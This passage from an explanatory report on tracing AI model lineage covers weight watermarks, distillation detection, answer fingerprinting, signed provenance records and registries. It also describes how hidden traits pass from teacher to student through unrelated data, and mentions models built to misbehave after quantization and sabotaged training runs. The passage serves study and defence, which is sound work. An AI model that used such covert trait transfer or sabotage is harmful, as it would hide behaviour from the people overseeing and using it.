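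LineageMark does this for contributors. Each person who fine-tunes the model adds a mark of their own, usually 32 bits long, and can later check for it with nothing but their own key and the suspect's weights. To write one bit, the contributor uses the key to select a group of weights wᵢ and give each a sign φᵢ of +1 or −1, then calculates

z = Σ φᵢwᵢ.

A positive z stands for 1 and a negative z for 0. If z has the wrong sign or is too close to zero, the contributor adjusts the weights until z is at least 0.5 from zero on the correct side. For example, if the bit should be 1 and z is −0.3, the sum has to rise by 0.8. Spreading that change over 8,000 weights moves each by only 0.0001. The method changes only weights that seem likely to stay stable, and repeats each bit in several weight tables.

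Later contributors have different keys, which select different weights and signs. Where the selected weights overlap with earlier ones, the changes mostly cancel in the sum.

Zhang and colleagues built chains of models with three rounds of full fine-tuning and four marks. They recovered all 32 bits of every mark at every stage, on three models and in three subject areas. In a separate stress test, 12 marks coexisted without any wrong bits. Two older weight marks were much less durable. After one round of medical fine-tuning, one kept 84% of its bits and the other kept 44%, which is no better than guessing.

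LineageMark's marks also remained error-free after 8-bit quantization and the random removal of 40% of the weights. After 4-bit quantization, more than 90% of the marks' bits were still correct. Fine-tuning damaged the marks only at learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) at least 20 times higher than in the main experiment. Zhang and colleagues didn't test merging.

The largest model tested had only 1.3 billion weights. On one GPU, choosing stable weights for it took 734 seconds, writing a mark took 42 seconds, and reading one took 39 seconds. If the time to choose weights grew in proportion to model size, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 11 hours of GPU time, which most companies could afford.

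Marking the smallest model changed its average score on three general tests by at most 0.1 percentage points. But this model scored about 50% on a test where guessing gives 50%, and 30% on another where guessing gives 25%. Those tests could hardly have revealed any damage, so the effect of marking on a capable model's quality is still unknown.

The marks show which contributors worked on a model's ancestors, but not in what order. They also depend on cooperation, because a contributor who adds no mark can't be traced this way. Everyone who downloads a contributor's version gets the same file, with the same marks.

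To find out which recipient passed a model on, the developer has to give each recipient a differently marked copy. This is practical for a limited release. A company that lends a 14-gigabyte model to 200 testers could number the copies with eight bits and store them all in 2.8 terabytes. If a copy leaked onto a public hub, as Mistral's Miqu-70B did, the company would know which tester had received it.

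Even then, a developer can tell from the mark whose copy leaked but not who leaked it, since somebody may have stolen the file from the recipient. Once a copy is public, every model built on it inherits the same recipient's mark, so the method can trace the first leak but not what happened afterwards.

### False ownership claims

A mark is convincing only if the claimant chose it before seeing the suspect model. With LineageMark, any key will produce 32 bits from any model of the right shape. A dishonest claimant could therefore invent a key, apply it to a model nobody had marked, and get a perfect match by claiming that the resulting bits were the planned message.

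GaussMark has the same weakness. Its guarantee assumes that the key is random and unrelated to the text. A claimant who built a key to fit a particular text could get a score in the thousands. A claimant could also try 1,000 random keys and present one of the ten or so that pass a 1% test by luck.

The remedy is to register the mark before releasing the model. The developer puts the key, the message, the exact test and the passing score in a file, then either deposits the file with a third party or publishes a dated digest of it, a short code that nobody could produce without the file. In a dispute, the developer reveals the file and anyone can check that it matches the digest. A developer who registers 1,000 keys and succeeds with one should have to meet a standard 1,000 times stricter than a developer who registers only one.

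Registration also helps when somebody adds a second mark to another developer's model and claims the model as their own. Both marks are genuine, but the original developer can point to an earlier registration and produce a copy without the second mark. The newcomer probably can't produce a copy without the original mark.

The test must also reject wrong keys. Zhang and colleagues tried 50 wrong keys against each of four marks. One of the older methods, ELLMark, accepted 176 of the 200 false claims. Registering an ELLMark key in advance would prove very little, since most other keys would pass too.

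LineageMark accepted one false claim in 200. Its threshold was 24 correct bits out of 32, which random guessing would reach about once in 290 attempts, so the result is roughly as expected by chance. That threshold is too lenient for a serious accusation. A threshold of 29 bits would reduce the chance of a false match to about one in 780,000 and, by the reported figures, would still recognize the marks after 4-bit quantization.

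A developer who reveals the key to prove a claim makes the mark much easier to remove from other copies. A sensible developer would show the key only to a neutral expert, or plant several independent marks and reveal one at a time. The expert should also run the test on unrelated models. If those models also pass, the claim fails, no matter how early the developer registered the key.

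## Can a distilled model be traced to its teacher?

A tester can often pick a student's teacher out of a short list, but only if the true teacher is on the list and an earlier version of the student is available for comparison. It is much harder to show that a model had a teacher at all, or that its maker collected the teacher's answers on purpose. The best-documented public accusations of 2026 rely mainly on records of who used the teacher.

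Comparing weights doesn't help when the student was built from a different base model than the teacher, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights. Evidence of the teacher has to come from the student's behaviour, the teacher's access logs or the training records of the student's maker. The training records would be the most direct evidence, and a few makers disclose the teacher. DeepSeek, for example, put both the teacher and the starting model in the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. But Chae and colleagues found that most makers don't disclose such influences in any standard way.

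### Ranking the possible teachers

An obvious test is to show the student text from each candidate teacher and see which text it finds most probable. This usually fails, because some models write such predictable text that almost any other model gives it a high probability. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, an earlier relative of the student that ideally had no contact with the teacher. The base model that the student started from is a good choice. Their method has four steps:

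1. Collect public questions and have every candidate teacher answer them.
2. For each answer, calculate the student's loss ℓ_S, which is the average negative log-probability per token. A low loss means that the student predicts the text well. Calculate the reference model's loss ℓ_R in the same way.
3. Score the answer as ℓ_R − ℓ_S.
4. Average the scores for each candidate and rank the candidates.

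Suppose the reference model has a loss of 0.90 on teacher A's answers and the student has a loss of 0.60, so A scores 0.30. Teacher B writes simpler text, on which the reference model has a loss of 0.45 and the student 0.40, so B scores 0.05. A is the more likely teacher because the student's later training improved its predictions of A's text far more, even though it still predicts B's text better.

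The tester needs grey-box access to the student and the reference model, but needs only text from the candidate teachers, so the candidates can include closed commercial models.

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models on about 1,000 answers from each of three teachers, using two sets of mostly mathematical questions. They kept the 19 students that improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, whereas the student's raw loss identified it for only two. In a separate trial, the right teacher already ranked first after the student had trained on 32 answers.

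An outsider rarely knows which questions the student's maker asked, but the method still identified all 19 teachers when the tester used programming questions instead. It was less accurate when the teacher had been given hidden instructions. When Llama-3.3-70B answered under an elaborate template that changed its style, the method was right for two of four students. Showing each candidate a few of the student's answers to imitate raised this to three.

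The reference model also has to be similar enough to the student. For students that started from an instruction-following Llama model and learned from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the method worked perfectly with instruction-following references and failed completely with base-model references.

Rawat and colleagues then tested the method on seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1. For all seven, it ranked R1 first among ten candidate teachers, but it failed when they removed R1's written reasoning and kept only its final answers. Many closed reasoning models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the method is weakest for the teachers whose owners complain most about copying.

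### From a ranking to an accusation

Some candidate teacher always ranks first, even if the student was not distilled from any model. Rawat and colleagues therefore report distillation only if the same candidate ranks first on two sets of questions, by a clear margin each time.

It is hard to say how large that margin should be. The threshold that worked best for the laboratory students gave the right answer in 65 of 76 laboratory cases, but in only 15 of 28 cases with the public models. The right threshold depends heavily on the teacher. Accuracy was 61% when the researchers set the threshold without any of a teacher's students and then tested it on those students. When the true teacher was missing from the list, the test wrongly named another candidate in five of 19 cases. It did much better on the public students of R1 when the threshold came from other students of R1, detecting six of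 the seven and wrongly naming no other candidate when R1 was missing.

Whenever the right answer in these trials was "none of these", the student had learned from a teacher that the researchers had removed from the list. None of the trials included a model trained without a teacher, so the rate of false accusations against such models is unknown.

### Marking the teacher's answers

A company that sells access to a model can get better evidence of distillation by watermarking the model's answers. An ordinary green-token watermark makes the model favour certain "green" tokens, and students trained on its text pick up a faint version of that preference. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the effect by favouring the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn.

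The company can't know in advance who will copy its model, so it uses a small proxy model to stand in for the student. The proxy gives each token a probability q, and L is the total probability of the half of the vocabulary that the secret key makes green. The company then adjusts each token's score in proportion to

q(1 − L) for a green token, and

−qL for a red one.

Suppose the proxy gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.01, and two red tokens 0.30 and 0.19. L is then 0.51, so the adjustments are about +0.245, +0.005, −0.153 and −0.097. The ordinary scheme would favour both green tokens equally, even though the second hardly fits the sentence. The new scheme mainly favours the first and barely changes the second, so it damages the text less.

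To test a suspect, the company runs it on n passages and measures g, the average probability that its next token is green. If the suspect has no connection with the key, g should be close to 0.5, and the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

If g is 0.52, this gives 0.45 for 1,000 passages, which is no evidence, but about 0.0003 for 10,000. With black-box access, the company can sample one token per passage and count the green tokens.

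The mark makes the teacher's answers noticeably worse. On school mathematics problems, the teacher was right about 80% of the time with a weak mark, 60% with a stronger one and 40% with the strongest. At a strength that left the teacher 67% accurate, the test detected 55% of students without flagging any of 100 unmarked models. The ordinary green-token mark lowered the teacher's accuracy by about as much, but only 24% of students were detected with it. In this experiment, the student had a different base from the proxy, and the tester saw only the student's outputs.

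Few customers would pay for a model that had lost so much accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to suspicious requests, but the mark then weakens as the share of unmarked text in the student's training data grows. Honest customers whose requests look suspicious also get worse answers without knowing why.

A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that the developer queried the teacher, because the developer may have picked up marked answers from the web. A company could largely exclude this possibility by reserving a separate key for each group of suspicious accounts. If a student then carried one group's mark, its developer very probably trained it on answers sent to those accounts. The company would need a stricter threshold for each extra key it tested.

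### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that nobody planted and that don't appear in its training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

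The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. A student with the same weights can learn to imitate this tendency by changing in much the same way as the teacher, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a model with a different base, the same internal change would usually have a different effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. A direction of change taken from one version of the model OLMo-3 also helped explain the outputs of its sister version, but directions didn't carry over between model families.

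In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much a shared base matters in small language models. They compared each student with control students taught by a teacher without the trait.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
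| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base therefore helps greatly but is not required. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favoured cats, another copy of that model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama model trained on the same lists did so in a few per cent, up from none. Skills can show the same gap. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to ordinary instructions reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, against about 27% for the unmodified model. A Nemotron student given the same kind of data reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

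The gap may disappear when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text. Tang and colleagues found some transfer with this method in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Outsiders can't use it on a chat service that returns only text, but a company can use it on its own models or any open model.

These traits fade slowly. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, gave a Qwen model a strong preference for owls and passed it down a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same base trained on its predecessor's numbers. The first students mentioned owls in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%. The trait may fade sooner in other chains, because the researchers chose two of their three chains for teachers that produced plenty of usable numbers. When the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth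 students never mentioned owls, though measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait. A black-box tester could easily miss a trait like this. White-box access may help, since Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights.

### Tracing both lines of descent

An investigator can compare weights to identify a distilled model's base model, then use the base model to help find the teacher. The base model can serve as the reference model in Rawat and colleagues' method, which needs a close relative of the student to work well.

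This also helps with the hard case where teacher and student share a base. The reference model shares whatever they both inherited from that base, so most of the inherited similarity cancels out of the score. Similarity from similar later training remains, so if two companies fine-tuned the same base on the same public mathematics problems, one company's model might look like the student of the other's.

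Identifying the teacher is especially important in a search for inherited flaws when both models have the same base, because subliminal learning can pass on a flaw even if the student's maker carefully filtered the training data. Anyone warning users about a faulty fine-tune of Qwen should therefore look for Qwen models trained on its outputs, as well as models built from its weights. If a student unexpectedly shares a quirk with a closed model, the closed model might have been built on the same base, but this is a weak clue because quirks sometimes cross between families.

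### Resemblance without deliberate copying

A developer who collects web pages will unintentionally train on some AI-written text, and Vo and colleagues note that chains of teachers and students can form by accident this way. Such accidental training doesn't make a model a descendant, but a test of the model's behaviour can't show whether the developer included the text on purpose.

Rawat and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their method to three well-known models. The clearest result concerned Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The finished model of March 2025 was distinctly closer in style to DeepSeek's R1 than the November 2024 preview had been. R1 came out between the two, so the dates fit, and the preview is a good reference model. Alibaba might have trained on R1's answers deliberately, or its newer training data might have included text that R1's users had posted online.

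R1 itself showed signs of o1, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI. One sign was that R1, like o1, uses special characters unusually often. On a measure of this habit, R1 scored 0.937, while four students that the researchers had trained on o1's answers scored between 0.057 and 0.073. This large gap suggests that the measure also reflects something else, probably the choice of reference model. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.83 when compared with the much older GPT-2 XL, but 0.32 when compared with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from its own family. R1's reference was an early DeepSeek model with far fewer weights, so its score may be inflated too.

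The best-matching teachers for GPT-OSS-120B were R1 and the preview of QwQ. OpenAI could have trained on outputs from these Chinese rivals, but the models may instead resemble one another because they were all trained on text from o1. Rawat and colleagues, who include an OpenAI employee, call the findings on all three models preliminary.

Tracing is harder still when a model has more than one teacher. X-Coder, a programming model, learned from several reasoning models, using questions that came from another model. A developer may also have one model write the answers and a second rephrase them, and nobody has established which of the two the method would identify. The method assumes a single teacher, so a candidate that ranks low may still have supplied part of the data.

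### The accusations of 2026

Access logs show who asked for the teacher's answers, which behaviour tests can't show. Lawfare reported that in February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Reuters reported on a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training this way, and Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. It accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

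The attributions rest on logs of IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic says the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign in progress and saw the accounts move nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

If Anthropic's description is accurate, ordinary use is an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls that would hold them back, and it hasn't published the logs for others to check. Its account also doesn't include any test of the finished Chinese models. The logs could show that the companies collected Claude's answers, but not how much of the material they trained on or how much it helped.

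The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student benefits. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the total, but Rawat and colleagues improved a small model's score on school mathematics from 38% to 51% by training it on only 1,000 answers. Some of the alleged exchanges would also leave little trace in a student's style. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning. Rawat and colleagues tested their method only on students trained on the teacher's text, so it might well miss a student trained using grades.

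In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

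The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K2 on answers from GPT-4o. They also describe resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide a customer's location, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. These details concern accounts and traffic. The agencies list the alleged teachers for DeepSeek and Moonshot but don't compare them with the companies' own models.

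The DeepSeek list also has a problem with dates. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, after the stated period and long after R1's release in early 2025. The claim can't be right as written, but DeepSeek did publish later versions of V3, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list. Moonshot's list includes GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI released publicly, so training on its outputs needn't have involved fraudulent accounts.

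Chinese officials rejected the accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling them groundless. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson credits China's progress to self-reliance, while saying that she had not read the specific reports. The commerce ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, defends distillation in general and doesn't address the alleged fake accounts and resellers. (Whether distillation breaches a licence, or makes the student a derivative in law, is a separate question.)

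A teacher's owner could test such a claim using its logs and the suspect model's weights, which several of the accused companies publish. The logs contain the exact answers the owner sent to the suspicious accounts. For each one, the owner could generate a second answer to the same question, with the same model and settings, and keep it private. A suspect model that never trained on the sent answers should assign the sent answer a higher probability than the private one in about half of the pairs. If it did so in 5,200 of 10,000 pairs, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be about 1 in 30,000.

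General resemblance to the teacher couldn't explain such a result, because both answers come from the teacher. Text from the web couldn't explain it either, unless somebody had posted those particular answers. The test might miss a company that had rephrased the answers or used the teacher only for grading. The owner would also have to keep the old model running. An independent laboratory could do the comparison under a confidentiality agreement, so nobody would have to publish customers' logs.

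## Could signed records and registries keep a reliable family record?

Signed records could show who declared a model's parent, when, and whether anyone has altered the file since. An outsider can check the declaration for a quantized copy by repeating the conversion. Readers still have to trust the maker's declaration for a fine-tuned or distilled model, although comparing weights can expose some false claims. So far, few makers publish enough for anyone to follow a chain of records from end to end.

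### What a record needs

A useful record has five parts:

- A hash of the model's file. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
- The hash of each parent's file. A merge has several, ideally with each parent's share.
- A description of the change, including the method, data, software and settings.
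- A signature. The maker calculates it from the record with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody edits the record, the check fails.
- An entry in a public log, which prevents the maker from quietly replacing or backdating the record.

The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and regularly publishes that final hash. Editing an old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of it could show that the operator had rewritten the log. Confirming that a log of n entries contains a particular record takes about log₂ n hashes, or about 22 for a log of the 3.27 million models on Hugging Face.

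Sigstore, a signing system for software, lets makers sign their work without guarding a secret key for years. A maker logs in with an ordinary account and receives a certificate that soon expires. The system then logs the signer's identity and the signature (*Sentry*, 2025).

### Following the chain

Suppose Lab A releases a base model, Firm B fine-tunes it for contract law, and a hobbyist, C, publishes a four-bit copy of B's model. Their records might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

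| Model | File hash | Parent's hash | Change | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | a41f… | none | trained from random weights | Lab A |
| Fine-tune | 7c02… | a41f… | full fine-tuning on contract questions | Firm B |
| Quantized copy | e95b… | 7c02… | rounding to four bits | C |

Someone who has downloaded the quantized copy can trace it in four steps:

1. Calculate the file's hash, e95b…, and find the record with that hash in the log.
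2. Check C's signature and read the parent's hash, 7c02….
3. Find the record for 7c02…, check B's signature and read the next hash, a41f….
4. Find the record for a41f…, check A's signature, and stop because this model has no parent.

The search also works downwards. If Lab A discovers a fault, it can look for every record that lists a41f… as a parent, then for every record that lists one of those models, and so on. Nothing like this existed in 2023, when researchers found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that no software linked the dataset to those models.

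If Firm B publishes no record, the user learns that the copy's parent has the hash 7c02… but not what that model was made from. If B's file is still online, the user can confirm its hash and compare its weights with those of likely base models. If B has deleted the file, the user can trace the copy no further. Lab A's search for a41f… finds nothing, so it never learns about C's copy, even though C's record is complete.

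If C publishes no record, the user can't even begin, since the quantized file's hash doesn't resemble its parent's. Even trivial edits change a file's hash, such as converting it to another format or correcting a line of text stored alongside the weights. Hashing each weight table separately would at least keep edits to the text from breaking the record. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, compared files this way because their conversion program writes a local file path into its output.

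Distillation is harder to record. A company that trains a student on a chat service's answers doesn't have the teacher's file, so it can't calculate the teacher's hash. Its record could name the service, the model version and the dates, but only the service's owner could confirm those details.

### Checking whether a record is true

A signature proves who made a claim, not that the claim is true. A company that has secretly built on a rival's model can sign a record that says "trained from random weights", and the signature will still be valid. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar problem, in which an attacker takes over a training cluster and the sabotaged model comes with genuine-looking records. Still, unlike a blank field on a hub, a signed lie ties a named company to a dated statement that it can't later withdraw.

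A checker can verify a quantized copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. This kind of check is routine for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai note that after a decade of work, independent testers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, with identical results.

Records for quantized models are far from complete. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Of the 198 that contained a suitable file, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for 148, but only 19 model cards named the release of the conversion program, and none gave the compiler, the type of processor or the relevant arithmetic setting.

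These details matter because the program rounds each small block of weights using the scale that it finds causes the least error. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the program picks. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get different files.

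Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. They reproduced one by following the model cards alone. When they also matched the arithmetic setting and the precision used for each weight table, they reproduced seven exactly on an ordinary PC processor. In a separate test, switching off the combined operation gave identical files on two types of processor in all four formats they tried. This change made the model about 0.06% worse at predicting text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

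Many conversions use a calibration file, which is hard to recreate. The file records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same model and text, but none of its 186 entries matched the published file exactly. Using their version changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 weight tables. The publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself and put its hash in the record.

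Accepting small differences instead of requiring an exact match would give a dishonest converter room to hide changes. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for normal variation, and a targeted edit escaped detection. Even an exact match shows only that the conversion was honest. If someone designed the original model to misbehave after rounding, the quantized copy will misbehave even though it matches its record.

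Fine-tuning usually can't be checked by repeating it. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the resulting rounding differences grow over many training steps. Two runs of the same recorded procedure produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the record is false. Running the training again also can't recover a lost training history. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the notes made at the time are the only authoritative account.

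Weight tests can partly make up for this. When a record names a parent, a checker can run the test by Zhu and colleagues on that one pair, which would expose a falsely claimed parent. But the test shows only whether two models are related, so it wouldn't reveal that the maker had skipped a generation or left out a teacher. A claim that a model has no parent is harder to check, because the checker has to compare it with every plausible ancestor.

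### What proofs of training cost

A proof of training is evidence that a particular training process really produced a model. In the simplest kind, the maker saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes their hashes before knowing which intervals a checker will choose. The checker then repeats a random selection of the stretches in between and sees whether the results are close enough. If a fraction f of the stretches is false, k random checks find at least one of them with probability

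1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of the stretches of training are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a run of 10,000 stretches, that means repeating 3% of the computing. Storing a copy of a 14-gigabyte model for each stretch would take 140 terabytes, plus the other data the training program needs to resume. Someone could cheat by switching models within a single stretch. Random checks would probably miss this, but the sudden jump in the weights would be easy to see.

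Cryptographic proofs avoid repeating the training or revealing the data, but they are extremely slow to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reported about 15 minutes of proving time for each training step of a model with ten million weights. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take over ten days. If the time grew in proportion to model size, the same 1,000 steps would take about 20 years for a model with seven billion weights. Methods have probably improved since, but they would have to become thousands of times faster before a small company could use them for an ordinary fine-tune.

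Secure hardware is a more promising route. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran on which data, so the buyer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the model's. Cesarano and Monperrus say this doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. They suggest checking repeatable steps, such as quantization, by hash and reserving special proofs for the training itself. This would help verify most of a model family, since so many descendants are quantized copies.

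### What makers use today

Software companies already publish bills of materials, machine-readable lists of the components in a program. The two main formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026) identifies a model by its hub name and a commit hash, a code for one version of a repository, and can point to a single quantized file within it. This works well while the model stays in that repository, but if someone uploads the same weights to another one, the commit hash changes even though a hash of the weights file would not.

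Uptake of AI bills of materials is low, which *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes to limited awareness, immature tools and formats that don't always work together. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers documents generated automatically for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Every document had the basic identifying fields, which guarantee 20 points, but on average only about a fifth of the model-card fields had content. The score counts filled fields without checking whether they are correct, so even a score of 100 would not establish a model's ancestry.

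Governments have begun to encourage better records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026) traces official support to 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that bills of materials should cover AI models. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements in May, including a hash of the model, the signature of the document's author, and the earlier models used for fine-tuning or distillation. This is closer to a family record than anything on a hub, particularly because it mentions distillation. But the list is voluntary, and it puts lineage in the model's general description, with no specific requirement for the parent's hash. A maker could comply by writing "based on Llama", which no program could reliably trace to a file.

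Information also tends to get lost when people retype it at each step. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the declared licences in 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no recognizable licence. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence used an unlicensed dataset. If gaps in records of descent are similarly concentrated, as they may well be, correcting the entries of a few hundred much-used models would repair a large share of the chains.

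Signing has made more progress among large companies. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free tool that can sign models of any format or size. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, automatically signed each upload under the uploader's account.

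A signature is of little use if nobody checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that run models still have to set up the check themselves. Many users also run a quantized copy made by someone else, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover. Whoever made the copy could sign it, but this would only prove that it came from them.

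Some developers keep fuller records for their own use. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute adapted DeepSeek-V4 for planning and scheduling problems. Its report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes a record for each of five stages: continued training, fine-tuning, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. When a stage finishes, the software writes a manifest (a small file describing what the stage did) next to the output and puts a copy in a central registry. The manifest stays with the weights even if the registry is offline.

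The system also grades the evidence for each link. A link counts as exact if the later stage read the earlier one's manifest, and as a "path match" if the later stage loaded its weights from the folder where the earlier one saved them. Otherwise, the system marks the link as missing. A public registry could copy these grades to distinguish a parent that software recorded from one that somebody guessed. Matching folders is a weak method, however, because a later run can overwrite the files in a folder, a change that a hash would reveal.

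The institute can add old experiments if their settings and files survive, but it can't replace lost notes. It also controls all five stages, whereas a public family record has to connect companies that don't trust one another. Cesarano and Monperrus list data licences, trade secrets and the fear of being sued as these companies' reasons for secrecy. They add that existing frameworks for signed build records assume a single parent. Listing several parent hashes would fix this fairly easily, but agreeing on what to disclose will be harder. As a compromise, companies could log only a hash of the full record and show the record itself to an auditor or a court.

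### Who could keep the registry?

A hub, an industry log and a state register would each cover different models:

| Registry | Who registers | Trigger | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | anyone who uploads a model | the upload | private models, other hubs, and parents that uploaders omit |
| Industry log | makers who choose to sign | signing a file | everyone who doesn't sign |
| State register, as in China | providers of certain public services | offering the service in mainland China | private use, services aimed only at other countries, and many models that people download |

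A hub is the best place to check a claim because it has the weights. It could hash every upload, link identical files automatically, and compare each fine-tune with its declared parent. Erfan and colleagues count about 1.15 million models on Hugging Face that were created in 2025, or roughly 3,100 a day. Comparing each with one declared parent seems practical. Searching for undeclared parents would take much more computation, and a maker who disliked the checks could move to another hub.

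An industry log could cover all hubs, since a file's hash is the same everywhere. A company could also log a private model without releasing its weights. But Sigstore's log records who signed which file, so it would identify a model's parents only if the signed document lists them. Using the log is also voluntary, and a company with something to hide has good reason to stay out.

A state can compel registration, at least from companies within its reach. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. A lighter procedure, called registration, applies to products that directly call an already filed model. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had counted 302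 filed services and 105 registered products.

The published entries show only part of a model's ancestry. The national list gives the filed model's name, the company, its location and the date, but has no column for a base model. If a company fine-tunes Qwen and files the result under a new name, the list doesn't show the connection. Products that use a filed model must display its name and filing number, which identify that model but not its parents. The authorities may know more than they publish, since under a 2024 technical standard, providers building on another company's base model were supposed to use one that had been filed.

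The Chinese rules exempt companies and researchers who don't offer their models to the public in China. A foreign developer who only posts weights on a hub probably wouldn't have to file either. The register was designed to control public services, so it was unlikely to contain more than a tiny fraction of Qwen's descendants.

Proposals elsewhere have concentrated on the largest models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued for a national registry in the United States. This could identify the base models of most important families, but a threshold based on computing power would exclude nearly all their descendants. Chae and colleagues cite thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a Californian law. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-weight model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly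 240,000 times less than the lower threshold. To register descendants, a state would need a different trigger, such as publishing a model or selling access to it.

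## What do laws and licences already require of those who build on a base model?

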